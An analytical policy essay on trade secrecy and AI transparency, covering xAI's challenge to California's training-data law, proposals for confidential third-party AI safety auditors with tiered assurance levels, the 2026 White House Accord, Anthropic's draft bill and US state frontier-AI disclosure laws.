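In its Supreme Court brief, xAI warned that states could force companies to reveal even internal discussions about whether a product was viable. Engineers who expect outsiders to read their doubts may stop writing them down. An auditor would then find a less complete record, and the company's own managers would miss the warnings too.

Compulsory access could also reduce what companies share by choice. A developer has a reason to publish less if it expects every voluntary report to soon become the legal minimum. xAI, for example, already publishes model cards, which report its models' results on tests, including one for political bias.

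Both effects are plausible, but their size is uncertain. Companies already know that a court may order them to hand over internal documents, and they still write things down. An assessor could also count missing records as a failure, which would give the company a reason to keep them. The risk to candour is much smaller when an auditor reads a discussion in confidence and reports only whether anyone acted on it.

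### Who gains from the claim of secrecy

Cofone and Strandburg, law professors at Oxford and New York University, question whether companies should judge their own need for secrecy. They treat this as a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the agent) acts on behalf of another (the principal) but knows more and has different interests. Here the agents are the companies and public bodies that design or use algorithms to make decisions about people, such as whom to hire or lend to. The principal is the public, which sees the decisions but not how much care went into them.

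Disclosure can expose a company to lawsuits and embarrassment and strengthen its competitors, while most of the benefits go to others. Cofone and Strandburg therefore expect companies to overstate the need for secrecy, even without bad faith. Outsiders can't easily correct this because the companies hold the evidence.

They also dispute the economic argument for secrecy. A trade secret is usually useful only until rivals rediscover or reverse engineer it, and the time this takes roughly reflects what the secret cost to develop. But a company never sells its hiring system to rivals, and the data behind it may be a by-product of its ordinary business that nobody else can obtain. Secrecy can then last much longer than the company needs to recover its investment. Patents, copyright or being first may also be enough to recover the investment without secrecy.

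Their other economic objection reverses Arrow's problem. The prospect of profit encourages good work only if buyers can tell good work from bad, and the public can't judge a system it knows nothing about. This objection applies well to advanced AI models, because customers can compare two chatbots' answers but can't tell which developer tested more carefully for dangerous abilities. The point about unlimited secrecy applies less well, because rivals can query a public model and often work on the same ideas.

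### When a claim is credible

Cofone and Strandburg accept that some secrecy claims are justified. They would first ask whether the information legally qualifies as a trade secret and whether any competitor could profit from it. The second question weakens secrecy claims by a government agency that built a system for its own use, because it has no competitors, and by a contractor that built one to order, because it has already been paid.

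They would then look at the system's error profile, meaning how often it wrongly favours or wrongly rejects people, and how those mistakes fall across different groups. An average can hide large differences between groups. In their example, a system is 90% accurate overall, but 97% accurate for one group and 65% accurate for another. These figures are consistent if the first group makes up about 78% of the people assessed.

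| Error profile | Strength of the secrecy claim | What Cofone and Strandburg would require |
|---|---|---|
| Few errors for any group | Strongest, because the quality probably took real investment | Limited disclosure that helps others improve on the system |
| Moderate errors, similar across groups | Uncertain | Enough to show whether the company cut corners |
| Moderate errors, worse for a disadvantaged group | Weak | A justification, then more disclosure if it is unconvincing |
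| Many errors for every group | Very weak | Extensive disclosure |

Disclosure would happen in stages. The company would first publish its system's error profile and how outcomes differ between groups, which Cofone and Strandburg believe would give competitors nothing useful. It might also have to describe its data sources and what it designed the system to do. If these disclosures raised concerns, the company would have to explain itself and might then have to reveal more. A company that could not produce an error profile would fail at the first stage.

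Access can be narrower for more sensitive material. Cofone and Strandburg prefer publication where possible, but details that competitors could exploit might go only to an auditor, an expert agency or a court. Researchers could also face limits on which tests they run.

xAI's case shows why the audience matters. The court accepted in March 2026 that datasets could be trade secrets in principle, but found xAI's account of its own too general, according to Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*. On appeal, California objected that xAI had not identified a specific secret it would have to publish, while xAI said that even a partial list of sources could tip off rivals, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports. Both could be right, since a company can't name a secret source in a public filing without giving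 it away.

But it could name the source to the judge in private. xAI cites court orders that protect AI training data, including one in a lawsuit against OpenAI, as evidence that such data are valuable. These orders commonly let the other side's lawyers and experts see trade secrets if they keep them confidential, so the orders are also evidence that a developer can show sensitive material to a hostile party without making it public.

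The appeals court heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had not ruled by 28 November, so the law remained in force. One judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that the ruling could affect other such laws too. According to Popular AI, the summary that OpenAI published under the California law lists broad categories such as public material, data from partners and synthetic data. It's hard to see what a competitor could learn from them.

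### How the companies could reply

Developers could object that the error profile was designed for a different kind of AI. Cofone and Strandburg acknowledge that it comes mainly from systems that predict or classify. A lender eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, but there may be no agreed right answer when a general-purpose model gives advice or writes a program. Cofone and Strandburg suggest using equivalent measures, such as a consistent bias in one direction. For dangerous abilities, though, much of the work is deciding what to measure. Hattingh's example of an easily copied test shows that the measure itself may be a trade secret, so even the supposedly harmless first stage could reveal something valuable.

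Cofone and Strandburg's argument is also weak on data sources. They imagine that Amazon has built a perfect system for hiring engineers, and say it could disclose its data, sources and labels without worrying about Google or Meta. That is reasonable for Amazon's own employment records, which Google and Meta can't get. But many sources for a language model are available to anyone who knows where to look, so xAI has a stronger case for hiding them from the public, though a much weaker one for hiding them from an auditor who has a duty of confidence and does not work for its rivals.

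Companies can also point out that outsiders have their own interests. An auditor may earn more from a longer investigation, and a researcher may benefit from a striking result, but neither bears the full losses from a leak. Cofone and Strandburg concede that intermediaries create new principal-agent problems and advise paying attention to who funds the intermediaries.

The companies' best reply is that a developer can reverse a wrongful refusal by granting access later, but can't undo the disclosure of a secret to a competitor. This is a good reason to begin with the least sensitive material and a small audience. But if the developer releases the model in the meantime and its own tests missed a dangerous ability, granting access later may not undo the harm.

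## The case for private auditors bound to confidentiality

A developer that shares its secrets with a private auditor under a duty of confidence reveals them to about as few outsiders as possible. People who favour this arrangement agree with the companies that many details should stay secret, but they don't want the companies to decide which of those details an outsider may examine. The auditor would examine the company in depth and publish conclusions that customers, investors and governments could rely on without seeing the evidence.

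Brundage and colleagues give the fullest account of this view. They think publication alone can't create enough trust, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. Self-assessment has a poor record in other industries, and governments may lack the staff and speed to do all the checking. Companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, prospective buyers, product-testing laboratories and the security firms they hire to try to break into their systems. Brundage and colleagues want AI developers to treat safety auditors in much the same way.

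Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain from more demand for audits. But the proposal would restrict how such organisations earn money and whom they can employ.

The auditor would also need the company's records, partly because an accurate test of one system can still give a false picture of the company. The developer may run a riskier version internally or loosen a safety filter a week after the test. It may also protect its public product well but leave the computers that store its model weights exposed. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when an auditor examines one part and wrongly treats it as the whole.

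### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how confident an auditor can be. At each higher level, the auditor sees more and takes less on trust.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasibility, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system, with chain of thought, word probabilities and the option to switch safety filters off; an organisation chart and written statements from the company | Most of what the company says about itself | Already feasible |
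| AAL-2, moderate | Some internals of the main systems; samples of training and testing logs; part of the training data; records of computing use, release decisions and incidents; staff in several departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving anyone | Early to mid-2026, with investment in protecting secrets and standardising methods |
| AAL-3, high | Full internals of every model; all training data; internal messages about safety; any other system, process or decision the auditor asks for | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027, with significant investment |
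| AAL-4, very high | All of this, plus tamper-evident records from the company's computers and inspections at short notice | Very little, such as the soundness of well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027, with significant investment |

Suppose a developer claims that it tests every model for the ability to carry out cyberattacks, and that managers read the results before release. At AAL-1, an auditor could spend a few weeks testing the model, read the written procedure and interview a few key people. They might report that they found no evidence that the model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. They couldn't say whether managers follow the procedure, because they would be relying mostly on what the company told them.

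An AAL-2 audit takes months. The auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests, reads the checklist and decision records for the release, and checks that the tested model is the one customers use. The auditor could confirm that managers followed the procedure for that release, and might catch the company presenting only its best results, but would probably miss a model nobody had mentioned.

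AAL-3 is closer to permanent supervision. Auditors stay for years, watch major decisions as managers make them, and account for the company's computing power to look for large undisclosed training runs. At AAL-4, auditors assume that a well-funded company is trying to deceive them. Several teams work independently, inspect buildings at short notice and take some hardware apart to look for tampering, and employees can earn rewards for revealing hidden computing. Brundage and colleagues borrow this level from arms control, and suggest that the United States and China might need it to verify an agreement on AI safety.

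They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for general-purpose AI that is no more than a year behind the best available, and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the two higher levels several million dollars a year, though they describe these figures as very uncertain. A large developer could afford any of these, so the exposure of its secrets is probably a greater deterrent than the cost.

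That exposure rises sharply between AAL-1 and AAL-2. An AAL-1 auditor learns mainly about one system, while an AAL-2 auditor may read part of the training data and see how the company divides its computing power between projects. xAI says a rival could exploit this kind of information.

But AAL-1 gives only weak assurance. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at this level, and acknowledge that some other professions would not call it an audit. The auditor can find obvious gaps and dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, but not deliberate concealment. If a developer accepts only AAL-1, the public still has to trust the company on most of the questions that made an audit necessary.

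### How auditors would see the secrets

The most sensitive material could stay on the developer's premises. Some auditors would read it there under a stricter confidentiality agreement, while the rest of the team worked on other parts of the audit. For less sensitive work, the developer could give auditors computers that it secures and monitors.

Companies considering a merger need to examine each other's business, but the deal may fail and leave them as competitors. They therefore give the most sensitive data to a "clean team", whose members stay out of business decisions in which they could misuse it. An audit firm could apply the same rule by keeping anyone who has read one developer's training records off its work for that developer's rivals.

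A developer can also divide its secrets among several auditors so that a single leak reveals less. But a problem may become visible only when someone compares two pieces of evidence, such as a test result and the minutes of the meeting that discussed it. Brundage and colleagues make a lead auditor responsible for combining the findings. That person would have to know a great deal about the company, even without reading every secret.

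Auditors also have secrets to protect, such as the questions in a safety test. If a developer sees them, it can train its model to answer them, and a good result is then little evidence of safety. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that hide the auditor's work from the developer, and a promise from the developer not to keep the questions or train on them without permission.

The developer could still refuse to show something, and under a confidential contract outsiders might never learn of the refusal. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw a negative conclusion from an unjustified refusal, as financial auditors do, and that an independent mediator settle disputes quickly. Developers would then have less reason to exaggerate the need for secrecy, because withholding information without good reason would lead to a worse report.

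The board, senior executives and sometimes a regulator would get the full report. Other employees and government bodies would get a lightly redacted version. The public would get a summary of what the auditor examined, at which level, and what they concluded, and the auditor would confirm that the summary was fair. Each finding would depend on stated conditions, such as a particular model version and set of safety filters, and would lapse if the developer changed them significantly.

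### Vetting the auditors

Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, had already worked out much of the institutional design. They compared 13 audit schemes, including ones for organic food, children's products and nursing homes. Wherever a company chose and paid its own outside auditor, the scheme required the auditor to be accredited. They proposed a board to oversee AI auditors, modelled on the American board for accountants. Brundage and colleagues develop the same idea in more detail.

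Vetting would start by checking an auditor's competence. An audit of a frontier developer requires knowledge of model testing, computer security and corporate governance, and sometimes of a specialist field such as biological weapons. Few organisations have all of this expertise, so the lead auditor would hire subcontractors to fill the gaps and take responsibility for the whole audit.

The people who will see the most sensitive material would then go through background checks and security screening. Anyone who breached confidentiality would face penalties, including liability for breach of contract and professional sanctions. The same checks and duties would apply to subcontractors.

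Conflicts of interest are another problem, since many AI experts own shares in the companies they would audit. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the audited company and require other team members to disclose theirs. Auditors would also have to keep consulting separate from auditing and avoid depending on one client. In other fields, the usual warning level is 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees coming from a single client. An auditor that earned all its fees equally from the six companies in the White House agreement would get almost 17% from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could take on other kinds of work.

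This requirement can conflict with secrecy. An auditor with many clients depends less on any one of them, but it also learns more secrets that its other clients would like to know. Separate teams for different clients would help, though a small evaluator may not have enough people to form them. Brundage and colleagues put Apollo Research's staff at about 15 to 20.

Cooling-off periods would stop people from moving directly between developers and the organisations that audit them, which would reduce the temptation to go easy on former colleagues or a possible future employer. If the periods also covered moves to a client's rivals, some secrets would lose their value before an auditor could join one. But a long ban could exclude many of the few people who understand these systems. Brundage and colleagues would allow a recent employee of a developer to do a narrow technical task as a subcontractor,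 but not to lead the audit.

An accreditation programme would turn these checks into a credential. Individuals would first show that they understood AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and could then qualify in specialities such as cybersecurity or biosecurity. Organisations could earn accreditation through their qualified staff and quality-control systems. Governments might require accreditation before buying AI for defence or health care.

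Auditors can pass every check and still do poor work later, so someone has to inspect the audits. In American accounting, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) does this. Congress created it in 2002 after the collapse of Enron, an energy company that had overstated its profits by $1.5 billion. Raji and colleagues explain that Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned consulting fees from the company and feared losing a very lucrative client, and that many people believe this contributed to the reckless accounting.

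Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. It would be a non-profit, so it could compete for technical staff by paying more than a government agency, but a government would approve its standards. It could inspect audits, impose fines and withdraw accreditation. It might also ask a second auditor to repeat an audit with the same access, to see whether the conclusions matched. Many of its board members would come from outside AI and auditing to prevent either industry from controlling it, and several governments could share the power to appoint the board.

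Such a body would increase the number of people who see a developer's secrets. Its inspectors might read the same material as the original auditor, and at AAL-3 an oversight body would receive every report in full. All of these people would need to be under a duty of confidence. Any statute creating the body should state what the body may disclose, because a company's rights could depend on those terms, as they did in *Monsanto*.

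### Who chooses and pays

In most of these plans, the developer would still choose and pay its auditor. Raji and colleagues collect a good deal of evidence that this makes audits worse. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental audits were more accurate when a common fund paid the auditors than when the audited firms did. Car owners who can choose their inspector tend to pick a lenient one and are less likely to return to an emissions-testing station that gives them bad results.

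Long relationships can have a similar effect. In an analysis of nearly 17,000 supply-chain audits, inspectors were more lenient with companies they had inspected before. Changing auditors regularly might help, but the evidence from accounting is mixed, and a new auditor needs time to learn how the company works. An AI developer would also have to show its secrets to another group of people with each change.

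Voluntary audits of hiring software show how vendors can influence outside audits of their products. Raji and colleagues report that Pymetrics helped frame its auditors' questions, and that HireVue controlled the scope of its audit and made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before reading the results. Raji and colleagues conclude that an outside audit may be no better than an internal one if the company chooses and pays the auditor, sets the scope and has little obligation to act on the findings.

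Brundage and colleagues largely accept the objection. They would forbid fees that depend on the result, but recognise that an auditor may still go easy on a client in the hope of more work or continued access. They would make developers and auditors disclose their financial ties and use standard contract terms, so that a company couldn't shop around for a lenient auditor. For AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay. The money could come from insurers, a regulator-run fund, large business customers or an industry-wide levy. Brundage and colleagues do not choose between these options, but wanted progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026.

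Insurers have good reason to want accurate audits, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But this applies only if they cover the harm, and some have started to exclude AI from their policies. A levy is closer to the common fund in the environmental trial. Developers might object that they would lose control over who sees their secrets. The fund could let them reject an auditor for a specific reason, such as current work for a rival, without letting them pick one.

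An oversight board wouldn't solve this problem by itself. The PCAOB oversees the financial auditors of American public companies, but the companies still choose and pay them. Brundage and colleagues themselves cite rubber-stamping in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis, when the PCAOB had already existed for several years. Until someone other than the audited company pays, the objection remains strong, especially for audits that rely on the auditor's judgement rather than on tests another person could repeat.

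### Whether accreditation favours established firms

Accreditation could also keep good auditors out. A small group that has invented a better way to test models may not have a quality-control department or anyone who knows how to apply for credentials, as large assurance firms do. The supply of experts is already limited. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessment of frontier AI when they wrote, and NTIA relays one AI company's warning that talent is concentrated inside private laboratories.

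Liability is another barrier for small auditors. A developer might sue over an honest but damaging report, and even a weak case could ruin an organisation of twenty people. Brundage and colleagues propose a "safe harbor", a legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice. It would not cover someone who removed or misused confidential information, so the developer could still sue over a leak.

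The proposal's main response to the worry about established firms is to let people without accreditation do limited parts of an audit, such as technical analysis. It also calls for training academics, including graduate students, as new auditors. A large professional firm could lead the audit and hire specialist evaluators to test the model.

This would bring small organisations some work, but the large firm would control the relationship with the client and probably the scope. It might also put its name to work it barely understood. Brundage and colleagues suggest that lead auditors should sign their findings, because signatures have improved results in financial auditing. Accrediting small specialists in their own field might protect newcomers better, because they could then report on it independently.

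Even a generous accreditation scheme would leave out journalists and campaign groups. Raji and colleagues credit such outsiders with some of the most important discoveries of bias in algorithms, and criticise policies that allow only a narrow group of auditors. They also say that non-disclosure agreements may compromise an auditor, and NTIA warns that these agreements can limit what outside testers share with the public. Auditors bound to confidentiality can see material that journalists can't, but they are a poor substitute for people who are free to publish everything they find.

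### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI) put part of this plan into practice. President Trump and executives from the six companies signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page document with four layers of control. A developer monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls are working, and an independent committee of the board receives reports from all three.

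Trump called the voluntary accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described it as "a start" that the whole industry could accept (The Hitavada, *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'*, 2026). Basu was less impressed, summing up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

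The original document gave no dates. Stan reports that the companies later agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force, which the director of national intelligence chairs. The companies have until 31 December 2026 to hire an auditor, form the internal team and announce a timetable for technical controls. The minimum internal standards for those controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so an auditor may start work before the company has settled what the auditor will check. The companies also aim to hold a board committee meeting by 31 January to review compliance.

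The accord shares some features with the plan of Brundage and colleagues, including outside assessment of company controls and reports to the board. But it leaves four important matters open:

- **Qualifications.** It doesn't define who can act as an auditor or what makes one independent.
- **Access.** It doesn't give the auditor a right to see any particular records or systems, or set a level of assurance.
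- **Confidentiality.** It leaves the protection of trade secrets to each contract.
- **Publication.** The auditor reports to the board committee, and nobody has to tell the public what the auditor found.

A developer could therefore keep its promise by hiring a firm with no experience of AI, showing it a few policy documents and sending the report only to its board. Another could keep the same promise by arranging a full AAL-2 audit and publishing a summary. The auditor also only has to assess whether the controls work, so a weak control could pass if it works as its designers intended.

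Audit firms have made some of the same criticisms. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could meet the same commitment through assessments of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which assesses companies' cybersecurity and technology. Her example is a firm that reviews controls it helped a developer design. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, defined criteria and independent checks on the quality of the work. She also says that technical evaluators and assurance professionals each bring useful skills, but neither group is automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

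A similar commentary, Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), calls for rules governing auditors. It adds that a credible market would protect those who do the work properly from competitors who undercut them.

These firms would profit from the rules they recommend. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as Desai's article discloses, and a requirement for accredited auditors would bring it customers and keep out cheaper rivals. Their points about independence are still persuasive, because Raji and colleagues made much the same points four years earlier from evidence in other industries. Their views on what accreditation should involve call for more caution, because established firms have an interest in requirements they already meet.

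### Anthropic's draft bill and the FRONTIER Act

Congress could turn voluntary audits into a legal requirement. In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had shown to lawmakers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the bill relies on independent evaluators who would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess a developer and its most advanced models. Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that the evaluators would not need a licence.

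Registration identifies the evaluators to the government, while a licence or accreditation would let someone check their competence, security and independence before they started, which is most of what Brundage and colleagues mean by vetting. The draft also lets developers pay their evaluators, provided the payment does not depend on the results. Brundage and colleagues consider that rule necessary but insufficient, because the evaluator may still want to be hired again.

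The draft is stricter about imminent risks of the types listed in the bill. An evaluator who found one would have to report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing the assessment, so a developer would struggle to keep the finding secret through a confidentiality agreement. But the duty begins only when the assessment is finished, and a less urgent problem, such as a manager skipping a required test, might never trigger it.

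Most of the criticism concerned the government's power to stop a model. The draft would allow this only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Stanciuc reports that the government would also have to prove its case to a court. Even if an evaluator found a serious danger and reported it promptly, the government might be unable to act.

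The main rival to Anthropic's draft bill is the FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls Anthropic's draft much weaker and argues that it could make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is under current law. An earlier discussion draft linked to the same sponsors, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), grouped independent verification with transparency and whistleblower protection. That combination would suit private audits, because an employee who can speak safely may tell the auditor about records the company has left out.

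Gold reported in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (2026) that the backlash put Anthropic on the defensive. The company promised to rewrite the wording that would override some state laws, but that change would not affect who can serve as an evaluator or who pays them.

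## The case for public disclosure and limits on secrecy claims

An auditor bound by confidentiality can publish its conclusions, but outsiders can't check the evidence. Supporters of public disclosure don't think this is enough for a technology that could cause mass casualties. The people at risk have no contract with the auditor and no say in choosing it. If the auditor is lenient with the company that pays it, the public may find out only after something has gone wrong.

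An honest auditor can miss things too, because a small team mostly looks for problems it already knows about. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, points out that people sometimes learn that an ingredient is toxic only after its maker has disclosed it. Training data could also contain problems that go unrecognized until it is disclosed, and the person who notices them might be someone no auditor would have thought to hire. The Knight Institute adds that large technology companies control what outsiders know about how AI systems work and how they affect public information, and that disclosure laws can disrupt these "information monopolies".

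Few advocates of public disclosure want developers to publish everything. Hattingh, a doctoral candidate at Yale Law School, accepts that AI companies have valuable secrets and that the law has good reasons to protect them. He objects that transparency laws protect these secrets even when the public needs the information to understand a serious danger.

### How redactions could empty a safety framework

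In September 2025 Hattingh examined bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan that would make developers publish their safety frameworks. Each bill let a developer redact whatever it considered necessary to protect its trade secrets, even if the public version no longer made sense.

A developer could redact a genuine trade secret that readers need, such as the whole procedure of Hattingh's easily copied safety test. Readers might learn that the company tests whether its model would help someone make biological weapons and that the model passed, but not whether the test would have detected a dangerous model.

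A developer could also redact embarrassing information that is only arguably a trade secret. The bills gave nobody a clear way to dispute a trade secret claim. They required developers to describe and justify their redactions as far as possible without revealing the secret, but set no standard for a sufficient justification.

These predictions are based on the wording of bills, and vague disclosures may be a bigger problem than redaction. California's law requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" ten subjects, such as setting risk thresholds and securing model weights. A company with a secret test could write a vague paragraph about testing and have nothing to redact. Hattingh acknowledges that developers would keep a lot of freedom over what they put in a framework, so limits on redaction would work only if the law also required enough detail.

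### A public-interest exception and a way to contest redactions

Hattingh proposes two changes. The first is an exception for information that is "necessary to reasonably inform the public" about a model's catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. A developer could no longer withhold such information just because it is a trade secret.

Suppose the developer with the easily copied test could show how often the test catches models already known to be dangerous. The developer would have to publish the test's premise only if the public could not learn enough about the risk from that rate or from any other disclosure that kept the premise secret. A legislature could also name things that always stay secret, such as model weights, and things that developers must always disclose.

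The second change would let the state contest redactions. The developer would send its redactions, with reasons, to the state attorney general, who would check them against the legal standard. If the attorney general objected, the developer could defend the redaction or suggest another way to inform the public, and would then publish a corrected version. Legislators could decide how strong the developer's justification must be, whether every redaction gets a review, and whether an independent body should conduct the reviews.

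Hattingh considers the exception more important because it would also shape what companies expect from future laws. But without a review, the developer alone would decide whether the exception applied to its own secrets, and he concedes that the exception might then barely change what companies redact.

Other industries already work under similar rules. Hattingh reports that federal rules on hazardous chemicals and several states' fracking rules can require a company to prove that its information is a trade secret if the government challenges the claim. Under the federal chemical rules, members of the public can petition for such a challenge. Some laws also limit secrecy directly. California's Public Resources Code excludes certain health and safety data from trade secret protection, and Pennsylvania can require disclosure of safety and environmental information about storage tanks even if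 the information is a trade secret.

An AI test method would probably be harder to judge than a chemical ingredient. The attorney general would need to know whether rival laboratories already used the method, and those laboratories might be keeping it secret too. The office would need expert advisers who didn't work for those rivals.

### Philip Morris v. Reilly and the cost of waiting

Hattingh wants legislators to act early because of the Takings Clause. Under *Monsanto*, a company's claim to compensation depends largely on whether it could reasonably have expected the government to keep its information secret. *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) suggests that such an expectation can arise without any promise.

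The case concerned a Massachusetts law that let the state publish the ingredients of tobacco products if doing so "could reduce risks to public health". The U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit invalidated the law. It found that Philip Morris had a reasonable expectation of secrecy, even though the state had not explicitly promised it, because American law had traditionally let tobacco companies keep their ingredients secret.

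Hattingh fears that today's AI laws could start a similar tradition. If states let developers withhold any trade secret for ten years, a developer could argue that it had invested on that understanding. A state that then wanted more disclosure might have to compensate the developer, or a court might strike down its law. An exception written into the first laws would put developers on notice that secrecy was not guaranteed.

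The danger is real but limited, because the First Circuit's decisions do not bind courts in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan, and Hattingh himself describes its reading of *Monsanto* as very broad. *Monsanto* also allowed the government to change the rules for data submitted afterwards, so a later legislature would have the most trouble with secrets developers already held. A cigarette recipe can stay valuable for decades, but many AI methods will be obsolete or widely known within a few years.

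### What the state laws allow

Three of the four states have since passed laws, though some of the final texts differ considerably from the bills Hattingh examined.

| State | Status | What a developer may redact | Who may see the full version | Whether an auditor reviews redactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | In force since 1 January 2026 | What is necessary to protect its trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws | Nobody has an express right | No audit required |
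| New York (RAISE Act) | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Essentially the same | Probably nobody by right, although the original bill gave access to the attorney general | No audit required |
| Illinois (SB 315) | Signed in July 2026; framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028 | The same as in California | The auditor; the state has no express right | Yes, by implication |
| Michigan (HB 4668) | In committee | Trade secrets and other sensitive information | The attorney general, on request | Yes, as part of a wider audit |

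The enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a developer to describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as it safely can, and to keep the redacted text for five years. An investigator or court might ask for that text later, but the law has no procedure for requesting it. A July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes amendments that would have required annual audits from 2030, but the final law does not include this requirement.

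California receives some information that the public doesn't. Large developers must send its Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Martinez, writing for the American University Business Law Review, points out that the redaction rule covers only published documents, so developers presumably can't redact these summaries. But developers write the summaries themselves, so they can leave secrets out.

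Martinez also points out that SB 53 expressly protects "the frontier developer's trade secrets" but does not mention those of an evaluator or data supplier. A developer could argue that other laws require it to redact a partner's information. It risks breaching a confidentiality agreement if it redacts too little and facing a state penalty if it redacts too much. Evaluators should therefore specify in their contracts what the developer may publish about their tests.

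Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes grounds for redaction that match California's and similar duties to justify redactions and keep records. The original bill would have let the attorney general read the full safety framework, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Developers will instead report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Legislators made this change to align the law with California's, which suggests they also dropped the attorney general's right to see the full framework, although the new office can make rules.

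The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will let a private auditor see more than the state does. The auditor gets access to unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no notes. The auditor checks compliance with the whole section on safety frameworks, including the rule that redactions must be necessary. An auditor who finds an important passage redacted without good reason should therefore report it.

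The developer then redacts the auditor's report before publishing it and sending it to the state. The developer could try to redact criticism of its earlier redactions, although it would need a permitted reason and the next year's auditor could object. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. But the act exempts unredacted audit reports the state holds from freedom of information requests, so legislators apparently expected the state to obtain some.

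Only the attorney general can sue under the Illinois act, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. But without a right to read the missing passages, the attorney general may not know when to sue. The 2025 Illinois bill that Hattingh examined would have let the attorney general request the full framework, but the enacted law instead gives that access to an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays.

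Michigan's bill would provide for an auditor and access for the attorney general. Hattingh doubts that the auditor would help much with disputed trade secrets, because the job is much wider than checking redactions and the auditor may lack the necessary legal expertise. The bill has made little progress since Representative Sarah Lightner introduced it in June 2025. LegiList's *HB 4668* (2025) lists its latest step as a referral to the House Committee on Communications and Technology on 19 March 2026.

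### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

AB 2013, California's training-data law, has no exception for trade secrets. It requires developers to publish a summary covering 12 topics, including where their datasets came from, how many data points they contain, whether they include personal information and when the developer collected them. The law applies to systems released since January 2022. Popular AI reports that it sets no penalties of its own, but that California could probably enforce it through the state's unfair competition law.

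xAI's case is still at an early stage. District Judge Jesus Bernal, who refused to suspend the law in March 2026, paused the case while xAI appealed. The pending appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law temporarily, so even a ruling from the Ninth Circuit might not settle whether the law is constitutional.

xAI makes two arguments under the Takings Clause. The more ambitious is that California is in effect appropriating its property outright. Hattingh knows of no company that has won a trade secret case on that basis. xAI also argues that the law damages its property so badly that it amounts to a taking. To decide this, a court would weigh the economic harm, the purpose of the law and what xAI could reasonably have expected.

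Hattingh doubts that a high-level summary would do much harm. For example, a developer with a secret rule for filtering data could say that it filters its data without revealing the rule. xAI has a better argument about models it has already released. California can argue that disclosure is a condition of selling in the state, but a company can't retroactively decide not to release an old model there. xAI also says it had been operating for a year before it learned of the planned rules. Hattingh answers that AI regulation was so new that no company could reasonably have assumed it would stay the same.

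xAI says the law violates the First Amendment by compelling it to speak. It wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, which would require California to show a compelling interest and a closely tailored law. Bernal applied a less demanding test, intermediate scrutiny, while California and its supporters favour a more relaxed test for factual information about products. Transformer reports that a broad ruling for xAI on First Amendment grounds could threaten the laws in California, New York and Illinois, because the argument doesn't depend on whether the information is secret. Ben Rashkovich of Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), which filed a brief supporting California with 28 scholars and civil society groups, thinks the courts will probably side with the state.

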